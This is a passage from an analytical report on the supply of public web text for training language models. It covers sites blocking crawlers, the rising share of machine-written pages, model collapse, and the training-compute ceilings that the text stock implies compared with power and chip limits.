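| 50% | Hypothetical | 9.5 months |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 2.6 years |

Losing 28 per cent of the text stock would move the central exhaustion date from January 2028 to about September 2027. The shift would be larger if datasets grew more slowly. At 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, the low end of Epoch's range, it would be about six months.

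But the 28 per cent figure covers only C4's largest sources. The figures for whole collections, 5 to 8 per cent, are better estimates of how much usable text sites have closed through robots.txt so far. Even if the restricted share kept rising by the 2 to 4 points a year that Longpre and colleagues projected, it would be between 13 and 23 per cent in spring 2028, which would bring exhaustion forward by two to four months.

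A change in default settings could close more text than that, and faster. If Cloudflare blocked training crawlers on every site it serves, and those sites held an average amount of text, developers would lose about a fifth of the web's text and run out three months sooner. Weiss and colleagues say that 36 per cent of the world's most-visited sites use Cloudflare. If developers lost that share of the text, they would run out six months sooner.

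### How well the conversion holds

The conversion assumes that blocked text is of average quality. If it is better than average, the effective stock shrinks by more than the raw count does. Heavy losses among news sites, medical publishers and the largest domains suggest that it is better, but the difference seems slight by the standards of the filters that developers use. C4 and RefinedWeb had already passed through quality filters, so the 5 to 7 per cent is a share of fairly good text. FineWeb-Edu passed through a much stricter filter, and its loss of 8 per cent, nine months after the 2024 audit, is about what Longpre's projection implies for ordinary collections.

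Fan's 8 per cent is probably somewhat too low, however, because Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt. The collection the researchers started with was already missing pages from sites that had blocked the crawler.

The loss also depends on when a site blocked crawlers. A block added in 2024 stops new visits but does not delete earlier copies. Common Crawl's archive, about a quarter the size of the indexed web, still holds pages from sites that have since blocked it. C4 dates from a crawl in April 2019, before any site could refuse GPTBot.

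Suppose a company had copied the entire indexed web by spring 2024, and 28 per cent of everything published since is closed to it. If the web grows by 10 per cent a year, the top of Epoch's range, text published since spring 2024 would make up 32 per cent of the stock in 2028. The company would be missing 9 per cent of the total, so it would run out of text less than six weeks sooner. A company that started crawling in 2024 would be missing 28 per cent and would run out four and a half months sooner.

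Old copies of sites that now refuse crawlers help only developers willing to use them. *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, applied current refusals retroactively, deleting pages from crawls going back to 2013, as Fan and colleagues did. The loss was larger in English than in other languages, which fits with refusals being concentrated in large English-language sites. Few commercial developers disclose enough about their training text for outsiders to tell whether they do the same.

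A developer relying on archives would have plenty of text, but its model would become more and more out of date, because archives cannot supply text written after they were collected. The lack of recent text would hardly change the forecast exhaustion date, since the forecasts measure only the amount of text. Longpre and colleagues regard this bias towards older material as one of the main consequences of sites refusing crawlers.

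Access also differs between companies, so each developer has its own stock, Sᵢ(t), and runs out when its dataset size, Dᵢ(t), reaches that stock. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google can see about twice as much of the web as the leading AI companies, because site owners who depend on its search traffic are afraid to block its crawler. If Google had the full 400 trillion tokens and a rival had half, and both had training sets of 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 that grew at Epoch's rate, the rival would run out in spring 2027 and Google in January 2028.

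Google's advantage in training data is probably less than twofold. Site owners can use a separate robots.txt entry, Google-Extended, to refuse the use of their pages for Gemini models without leaving Google's search results. In Longpre's audit, sites with nearly a tenth of the tokens in C4's largest sources had done so. If Google respects their choice, it cannot train on everything its crawler can fetch.

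Deals with publishers widen the differences further. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers and refused those of its competitors. Text on those sites remains part of OpenAI's stock but is lost to rivals without a deal.

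## New human writing and the spread of machine-written pages

The forecasts assume that people will keep adding new text every year. That assumption has become less reliable since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some people now ask chatbots questions they used to ask on public forums, and language models write a growing share of new web pages.

### How the forecasts let the stock grow

In their 2022 model, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that most text comes from ordinary internet users. They estimated the amount written each year by multiplying the world's population, the share of people online, and the number of words each user writes. They took the population from United Nations projections and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share online, which rose from nothing in 1990 to half in 2018. Because changes in people's habits were hard to model, they held each user's output constant,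 at between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year. The stock is the sum of every year's writing so far.

For text written by internet users, the annual growth rate is one year's writing divided by everything written before it. This rate falls over time because the total keeps rising after the number of users levels off. The model gave a rate of about 8 per cent for 2022. The forecasters combined it with other estimates, which ranged from 5 per cent for recorded speech to 17 per cent for Common Crawl, and settled on about 7 per cent, slowing to 1 per cent by 2100. They assumed that high-quality text grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year, in line with the world economy, because professionals such as scientists and authors write much of it.

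For their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues looked at Google's index. A researcher can estimate its size by searching for a word that appears in a known share of web pages and scaling up the number of results. An earlier team had done this for nine years and found that the index fluctuated around a stable average. The result surprised Villalobos's team, since the number of internet users was growing by 1.8 per cent a year and Wikipedia pages by 2.6 per cent.

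The forecasters offered three explanations for why the index is flat. Between 2 and 16 per cent of web links break each year, so old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. Google may keep its index at a fixed size for economic reasons and drop the least useful pages. Or Google and Common Crawl may both miss growth outside the West, where most new users live. Under the first explanation, a company that keeps its own copies has a growing stock even though the index is flat. Under the other two, the index understates the size of the web. The forecasters settled on growth of 0 to 10 per cent a year.

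The assumed growth rate of public human text hardly affects the forecast exhaustion date, because training datasets grow much faster than the stock of text. Raising the assumed rate from zero to 10 per cent a year delays exhaustion by about five months. If everyone had stopped writing in public in spring 2024, a forecast that assumed 7 per cent growth would have been three and a half months too late.

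### Whether people still write in public

The clearest fall in activity is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists the published estimates. One team compared the site with other websites and found that activity fell by 25 per cent. Another made comparisons within Stack Overflow and found an average fall of 14 per cent, which reached 27.9 per cent over time. An early version of that study had put the fall at 2.6 per cent. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the 25 per cent fall came within six months of ChatGPT's release and was steepest for the most widely used programming languages.

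Huxiu's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from more than 200,000 a month to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The article names no source, and it also gives 200,000 as the level at the site's peak in 2014, so some of the decline probably came before ChatGPT. The much smaller Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for people who write programs for the Ethereum blockchain, received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). Some of its problems began before chatbots, when the share of accepted answers written by users with the highest reputation scores fell from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 10.9 per cent in 2022.

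Easy questions on Stack Overflow have fallen faster than harder ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sampled 30 questions a day over five years and used an AI model to sort all 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions averaged a third of the total before generative AI arrived and made up about 6.7 per cent three years later. The remaining questions should be better training text per token.

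Sources disagree about who has stopped contributing. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites research in which newer users left and experienced ones stayed. Huxiu describes an analysis of 24,304 active contributors in which the most skilled were more likely to leave, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9 to 25.7 per cent.

Reddit has had no comparable decline. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law, health and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities whose members mostly share projects and photos. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with the same months a year earlier, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities. The data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

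They repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and got apparent effects as large as the published ones. Reddit's communities were already growing at different rates, and without a control group, those existing trends could look like an effect of AI. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, lost 18 per cent of their posts relative to the hobby groups after the launch, but they had been shrinking at about that rate for years.

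Post counts could stay steady even as human writers left, if machine-written posts replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector over 274,411 posts and found that the share of machine-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. The difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the smallest decline that others had reported for Reddit. But their main comparison of post counts covers only the first six months, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now.

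The evidence for Wikipedia and news sites is thinner. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study that found only limited effects on contributions to Wikipedia. The best measurement for newspapers is of who writes the articles, not how many they publish. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9 per cent contained text that detectors classified as AI-generated, mostly in small local papers.

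These losses would barely change a count of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues put Reddit's output at 75 billion tokens a year, but the daily post counts in their paper imply only about 5 billion. The indexed web holds around 100 trillion good tokens. If Reddit had closed in April 2024, the exhaustion date would have moved by about a day. The losses do harm particular kinds of knowledge. Answers from 2018 still help with the software of 2018, but a model can't learn from them how to fix a bug in a program released last month.

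### How much of the web machines now write

Estimates of the machine-written share range from 10 to 74 per cent. All of them depend on detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of machine writing. Detectors can flag human text (a false positive) or miss machine-written text (a false negative).

The highest figures come from samples of new pages. A 2025 study of 900,000 pages by the marketing company Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), reported that 74 per cent of new pages included AI content. Another marketing firm, Graphite, ran a detector called Surfer on 65,000 English-language articles and list-style pieces from Common Crawl in 2025. It counted an article as machine-written if Surfer attributed half of it or less to a human (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). Graphite tested Surfer on articles from before ChatGPT and on articles the firm had generated.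 TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports a false positive rate of 4.2 per cent and a false negative rate of 0.6 per cent.

Graphite repeated the study in 2026 with 55,400 web addresses and three other detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that machine-written articles made up 35.9 per cent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that the share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

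*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found a lower share among new websites. By mid-2025, a commercial version of the detector Pangram classed about 35 per cent of them as machine-written or machine-assisted. The researchers drew monthly samples for August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. They took the oldest copy of each address and tested its longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. In an accuracy test, Pangram made no errors on passages of more than 50 words, but that test used only 20 human and 20 machine texts of each length.

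*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. A free version of the detector Pangram found signs of AI writing or editing on 10 per cent of the pages from July 2026. It also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake.

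Visokay and colleagues used 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They scored every page with the free Pangram model and also scored the English pages with Binoculars, a detector that works on a different principle. They estimated the false positive rate from snapshots taken before 2022 and the miss rate from collections of known machine text, and corrected the results for both. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with an interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent.

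| Study | Pages | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs | New pages, 2025 | Any AI content | 74% |
| Graphite | New English articles, since early 2025 | Mostly machine-written | About 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Machine-written or assisted | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Signs of AI writing or editing | 35% |
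| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages, August 2026 | AI wrote or edited text | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | AI wrote or edited text | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each team counted. Samples of the whole web give lower shares of machine-written text than samples of new pages because they include old pages, and a page unchanged since 2015 cannot contain chatbot text. Ahrefs counted pages with any AI content, while Graphite counted only those that were mostly machine-written. Graphite also left out shops, company sites and other pages that aren't articles.

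The gap between 10 and 33 per cent for English pages is harder to explain, since both teams used the same detector on the same archive a month apart. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of real text, which make up about 42 per cent of Common Crawl's captures. If the Pew team's sample had the same proportion of these short pages and the detector flagged none of them, 10 per cent of all pages would be about 17 per cent of the longer ones. Visokay's team also estimates that the detector misses over a quarter of English machine text, and correcting for this would raise the share to a little over 20 per cent. The remaining difference may come from the teams' separately chosen cut-off scores, or from Visokay's statistical model, which can't fully separate a rise in machine writing from a change in how much of it the detector catches.

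Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay's estimate of the share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. If half of new pages were machine-written and nothing else changed, the overall share would climb towards a half, but more slowly each year. The faster climb suggests that the machine-written share of pages other than articles is catching up, or that site owners are using AI to rewrite old pages.

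Readers see less machine-written text than the counts imply, though crawlers collect pages whether or not anyone reads them. Graphite found that machine-written articles seldom appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers, TechRadar reports. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by how many well-connected sites link to them, and found machine text on 11.6 per cent of pages in the best-connected group and 27.5 per cent in the least-connected one. The two least-connected groups, which include small businesses and personal sites, account for nearly four fifths of the increase since 2021.

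### What contamination does to the count

Epoch meant to count human text, but its estimate of the indexed web includes every page Google lists. If machine text spread at the average pace Visokay and colleagues measured, about 7 per cent of pages contained it in spring 2024, when Epoch made its forecast. Removing those pages from the stock would make the exhaustion date about a month earlier. Repeating the count in August 2026 and again treating every page as human would give a date almost four months too late.

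The spread of machine text has a more serious effect on growth. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share of pages without machine text fell from about 84 to 76 per cent, a drop of nearly a tenth. If the total number of pages grew by 10 per cent that year, the top of Epoch's range, the number of these pages stayed about the same. If the total grew by 5 per cent, their number fell by about 5 per cent. A forecaster who measured only the total would see a growing supply in both cases.

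This calculation overstates the loss because it treats a page that a person wrote and AI then edited as no longer human-written. It also counts pages instead of words.

Developers who try to remove machine text also lose some human text. If machines wrote 330 of 1,000 English pages, the free Pangram model, at the settings Visokay and colleagues used, would catch about 240 of those and wrongly discard 30 of the 670 human pages. Machine text would still make up 12 per cent of what was left. The detector did worse in languages other than English, where it caught only 36 per cent of machine text. It also flagged 28.5 per cent of the bilingual pages from before 2022, although people must have written nearly all of those pages.

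Filtering also takes computing power. Visokay and colleagues measured the detector's speed at about 30 pages a second. At that rate, a thousand copies would need three months to process the 250 billion pages of the indexed web. A large company can afford that, and filters that need less computing can discard most of the junk first.

Another option is to keep only well-connected sites, but dropping the two least-connected groups would remove 70 per cent of the pages and bring exhaustion forward by about 1.4 years. The DCLM paper also found that choosing pages by their links made a model worse.

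### Model collapse

Besides distorting the count, machine text might harm the models that train on it. In an experiment published in Nature in July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. The models got steadily worse. According to Huxiu's summary, rare patterns disappeared first, and later the output became monotonous. The researchers called this model collapse.

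Rare patterns disappear first when models train on pages written by earlier models. Suppose a fact appears on one web page in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new pages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is about 37 per cent. If the fact is missing, a model trained only on those pages cannot recover it. This risk recurs with each generation of models, but it is close to zero for common facts.

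Each generation of machine text in the experiment replaced everything before it. In a 2024 reply, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that new text on the web joins the old text instead. They repeated the process with language models and other kinds of models. Performance collapsed when they threw the old data away, but not when they kept the original data and added each new generation to it.

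They also proved this for a simple case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of random error, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the batch added in generation i makes up 1/i of the total. Its random error shifts the model by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much to the expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the expected squared error never reaches 1.65 times its first-generation value, however many generations follow.

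The present web is much closer to the second case, since about three quarters of its pages contain no detectable machine text. But the proof doesn't show that machine text is harmless, because it allows an error 64 per cent larger than with human data alone. A training set filled with recent pages would also have a higher share of machine text than the web as a whole.

The latest large-scale evidence is indirect. OpenAI's pretraining losses on held-out code fell faster in 2026 than in earlier years, while machine-written pages also spread faster, so contamination has not stopped the leading models from improving. But OpenAI chooses its training text carefully, and an average loss on code would hardly reveal whether a model lacked rare facts.

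Dolezal and colleagues found that the machine-written or assisted websites in their sample were 33 per cent more similar to each other in meaning than the human-written ones, and that similarity across all sites rose in months with more machine text. So some of the narrowing that Shumailov and colleagues saw in models is already present in the text that future models will train on. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of factual accuracy or of variety in style. They also note that nobody knows whether collapse happens only when a line of models trains on its own output, or also when models train on text from many companies' models.

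### The value of text from before late 2022

A developer can treat text from before ChatGPT as human without running a detector. Visokay and colleagues checked this by running a newer commercial version of the detector Pangram on 20,100 pages from snapshots taken before 2022, and it flagged two as machine-written.

It is often hard to tell how old a web page is. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the pages in the Pew sample had a publication date in their code, and an owner can rewrite a page without changing its date. The text in a stored copy, however, must be at least as old as the copy. Old pages are also disappearing. If 2 to 16 per cent of links break each year, between 8 and 50 per cent of the links that worked at the end of 2022 will have broken by the end of 2026. Companies that crawled the web before ChatGPT therefore have copies that a new company can only partly replace from public archives.

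Using only this older text would not reduce the supply by much. By the years-left rule, if the web grows by 10 per cent a year, a developer using only a complete copy of the web up to the end of 2022 would run out about seven months sooner than one who also used all later pages. The difference is smaller if the web grows more slowly.

Models still need recent human text to stay up to date, though, and Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries about the supply. He asked Axios what would drive future models if people stopped creating "knowledge that is independent of these models". Government and university sites are among the safer sources, since Visokay and colleagues found machine text on only about 6 per cent of those sites' pages. But programmers used to explain new software to each other on sites like Stack Overflow, where the number of questions has fallen most.

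## The training compute that the stock can support

Developers budget training runs in FLOP, and forecasts of electricity and chip supply convert easily into the same unit. Expressing the stock of text in FLOP therefore makes it possible to see which limit developers would reach first. The conversion needs no assumption about how fast datasets will grow.

### From tokens to FLOP

A compute-optimal run uses 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. With D for the effective stock in tokens, N for the number of parameters and C for training compute,

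N = D/20

C = 6 × N × D = 6 × (D/20) × D

C = 0.3 × D².

For 400 trillion tokens, D² is 1.6 × 10^29, so the largest compute-optimal run takes 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues round this to 5 × 10^28. The model would have 20 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

A developer who overtrains by a factor of k uses 20 × k tokens per parameter, so the same text supports a model 1/k the size, and the maximum training compute, C, falls to 0.3 × D²/k.

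| Effective stock | Parameters, compute-optimal | Compute-optimal ceiling | Overtrained 5 times | Overtrained 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 5 trillion | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 400 trillion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^28 | 9.6 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^27 |

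Villalobos and colleagues put the ceiling on training compute at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP for models overtrained fivefold, which corresponds to a stock of 316 trillion tokens. This stock is smaller than their 400 trillion figure because overtrained runs would reach the limit a year earlier, when the web is smaller.

Developers can already reach the compute in the last column. The largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Overtraining by a factor of 100 at that scale would take 408 trillion tokens, the whole effective stock. In practice, developers reserve such high ratios for small models. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of nearly 100 and the 70-billion-parameter version by about 10, and Villalobos and colleagues note that developers tend to overtrain models near the frontier less because of the cost.

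The ceiling counts effective tokens, so it understates the compute needed for a run on repeated text. By Chai and Xiong's measurements, five passes over 100 trillion good tokens are worth about 300 trillion new ones. The model would still have to process 500 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10^28, and it would perform no better than if it had trained on the 300 trillion new tokens.

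### Why the uncertainty squares

Because the ceiling depends on the square of the stock, a tenfold range in the stock produces a hundredfold range in the ceiling. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the effective stock is 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, which gives ceilings from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

The same tenfold uncertainty moves the exhaustion date by only 2.6 years, because datasets grow so quickly. The forecast that text will run out around 2028 is therefore fairly firm compared with the estimate that it will support runs of up to 5 × 10^28 FLOP, even though both come from the same stock.

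Squaring the stock also magnifies any correction to it. A developer who lost 28 per cent of the stock to sites that refuse crawlers would run out only four and a half months sooner, but the compute ceiling would fall by almost half. If the strict DCLM filter is the right standard and the supply of good text is a quarter of Epoch's central figure, the ceiling falls to a sixteenth, or 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

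### Growing the model on fixed text

A developer can go past the ceiling by undertraining, which means enlarging the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effect using the loss formula with its corrected constants and a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. They concluded that undertraining could give the equivalent of up to 2 further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but would require 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more compute. Progress would continue for three to six years, slowing throughout, and then level off.

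When the amount of text is fixed, a developer can reduce only the size penalty in the loss formula. The next table shows both penalties, calculated from the corrected constants. Its last column shows the increase in compute that would have produced the same loss if the developer had been able to enlarge the model and the text together.

| Compute, relative to the ceiling | Parameters | Size penalty | Text penalty | Sum | Worth, in compute-optimal scaling |
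|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2.7 × 10^28 FLOP) | 15 trillion | 0.0126 | 0.0106 | 0.0232 | 1 |
| 10 times | 150 trillion | 0.0057 | 0.0106 | 0.0162 | 7 times |
| 100 times | 1,500 trillion | 0.0025 | 0.0106 | 0.0131 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 15,000 trillion | 0.0011 | 0.0106 | 0.0117 | 47 times |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.0106 | 0.0106 | 83 times |

The loss must eventually plateau because the text penalty sets a floor. Each doubling of the model removes about a fifth of the remaining size penalty, so the gains shrink towards zero, and even an infinitely large model would still have the text penalty of 0.0106. The first tenfold increase in compute keeps most of its value, but the third is worth less than a doubling.

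By this calculation, "up to 2 orders of magnitude" is slightly too high. A hundredfold increase in compute gives 1.4 orders of magnitude and a thousandfold increase gives 1.7, while reaching the maximum of 1.9 would take unlimited compute.

The three-to-six-year range depends on how fast compute grows. If it grows 4.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years and a thousandfold increase about four and a half. The thousandfold increase takes six years at 3.2-fold annual growth, the rate Epoch's figures suggest if companies stop lengthening their training runs.

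All of this extrapolates about a thousandfold from the models behind the formula, which had at most 16 billion parameters. The formula also has no term for overfitting. The 300 trillion effective tokens represent about 100 trillion distinct ones, so a model with 1,500 trillion parameters would have 15 parameters per distinct token. Lovelace and colleagues found that the penalty for repetition grows with this ratio, so the plateau could come earlier than in the table. But the stronger weight decay and averaging that Kim and colleagues used would delay the plateau.

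### Power and chips

Epoch AI's August 2024 study of the limits on training runs began by extrapolating the trend in compute. If compute grew fourfold each year from the runs of 2024, a run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and supporting equipment.

Power demand would grow much less than 5,000-fold. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, developers to halve the remaining power use by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times as much power as Meta used, or some 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together used about 20 gigawatts at the time.

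For chips, Epoch AI projected that by 2030 one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s in a single training run. The last column of the table shows how much text a compute-optimal run of each size would need, calculated by reversing the ceiling formula.

| Limit in 2030 | Largest run | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 180 to 1,000 trillion tokens |
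| Power across several sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 260 to 2,600 trillion |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 580 to 4,100 trillion |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3,200 to 18,000 trillion |
| All limits together, central estimate | 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion |

Epoch AI concluded that power would limit training compute first and chips second. That ranking depends on counting images and video as training data. Counting only text, Epoch AI estimated that the roughly 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web would support at most 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of the 2 × 10^29 that power and chips would allow.

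If the effective stock is 400 trillion tokens, as the 2024 paper estimates, text runs out at a quarter of the feasible compute. If developers also overtrain by a factor of 5, it runs out at a twentieth. Without overtraining, power is the first limit only if the effective stock exceeds 820 trillion tokens. If the stock in 2030 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 400 trillion and as wide as Epoch's interval, the chance that it exceeds 820 trillion is about 15 per cent.

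Adding the 400 trillion tokens that Epoch AI allows for images and video brings the total to 900 trillion and the ceiling to 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP, just above the limit set by power and chips. The study puts the gain from images and video at ten times the compute, but the squared formula gives only about three times for these figures. A tenfold gain would need a little more than three times the data, which is the most optimistic reading of the study's summary.

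A company without enough electricity also cannot do the training run at all, whereas a company without enough text can still do it but gets less benefit from it. A developer with 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 300 trillion tokens would have 7.4 times the compute-optimal ceiling. By the loss formula, its run would be worth as much as a compute-optimal run at 6 times the ceiling. So even if text is calculated to be the first limit, the shortage would remove only about a fifth of the value of the extra compute up to 2030. Reaching the plateau would take 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling, which is beyond anything in Epoch AI's ranges for power by 2030.

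Growth since 2024 is a partial check on the hardware estimates. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that new chips would get 44 per cent faster each year, so the total computing power produced would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Its *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, within that range. The record computing power of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year.

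The largest companies already have the hardware for training runs far bigger than any known one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running all of those chips at half speed for 100 days would deliver about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, some 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That exceeds the ceiling for a stock of 100 trillion tokens, and also the ceiling for 300 trillion tokens with fivefold overtraining. OpenAI would not use all its chips for one run, because it needs them to serve users and run experiments, and they are spread over several sites.

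A company may stop well short of every ceiling on training compute because it has better uses for the compute. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. Money is also a limit. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that funding can't sustain the current growth in pretraining compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out around the same time.

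### Compute that needs no new human text

The ceiling applies to pretraining on human text, so a developer that spends half of its compute on reinforcement learning can use twice the ceiling in total. With 400 trillion tokens, the developer would reach the text and power limits at the same point if pretraining took 24 per cent of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If pretraining took a smaller share, the developer would reach the power limit first. The plateau in the loss formula wouldn't stop the gains from reinforcement learning, because they come after pretraining.

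Machine-written text could also raise the limit on training compute, but Epoch AI estimated that generating it would roughly double the compute of a training run. The estimate assumes that a developer uses an existing model to write the training text for a new model with 10 times the training compute. Reasoning step by step makes the existing model's output about as good as that of a model trained with 10 times the compute, but requires about 10 times as many tokens. The existing model has about a third as many parameters as the new one, and producing a token takes 2 operations per parameter. Generating each usable token therefore takes 10 × 2 × N/3.2, or about 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters in the new model. Training on it takes another 6N. Epoch AI called this approach very speculative because nobody had yet shown it working for pretraining at the frontier.

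### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the derivation counts only the active parameters. With r for tokens per active parameter, the ceiling becomes

C = 6 × D²/r.

Setting r to 20 gives back 0.3 × D². A higher r means that the text runs out at a lower level of compute.

It makes sense for r to be higher in these models, because their quality depends mostly on total parameters, while the compute they need depends on active parameters. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compared formulas for predicting the loss and found that total parameters alone gave a fit of 0.926, where 1 would be perfect, and active parameters alone gave 0.641. A developer can therefore add experts with almost no extra compute, cut the active parameters, and use the saved compute to train on more text.

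*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits one formula to conventional and mixture-of-experts models, using more than 280 trained models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. At every compute budget, the best design had fewer active parameters and used more training text as the number of experts rose. With 32 experts, the best number of tokens per active parameter was 6.5 times the best number for a conventional model at 10^20 FLOP, 4 times at 10^21 and 2.4 times at 10^22.

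The next table applies these multiples to the rule of 20 for a stock of 400 trillion tokens. The last three rows use the ratios of real models instead.

| Case | Tokens per active parameter | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, compute-optimal | 20 | 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 32 experts, multiple found at 10^22 FLOP | 48 | 2.0 × 10^28 |
| 32 experts, multiple found at 10^21 FLOP | 80 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
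| 32 experts, multiple found at 10^20 FLOP | 130 | 7.4 × 10^27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (conventional) | 40 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | 400 to 480 | 2.0 to 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,640 | 5.9 × 10^26 |

The rows for 32 experts are not forecasts, because the multiple shrinks as the budget grows. If the fitted trend continued, mixture-of-experts models would need less text than conventional ones above about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the ceiling. Other scaling laws imply different trends. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that adding experts mainly changes the constants, not the exponents. The ceiling would then still grow with the square of the stock but would be lower by a fixed factor. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), by researchers at Tencent, finds that the best share of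 active parameters falls as models grow. If text keeps pace with total parameters, compute would then rise more slowly than the square of the text, and the ceiling would be lower still for the largest models.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is in doubt. In the experiments of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best ratio for conventional models was only about 5, perhaps because they trained on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered collection. A ratio of 5 would raise the ceiling for 400 trillion tokens to 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, level with the limit from power and chips. But such strict filtering would leave far fewer than 400 trillion tokens to train on.

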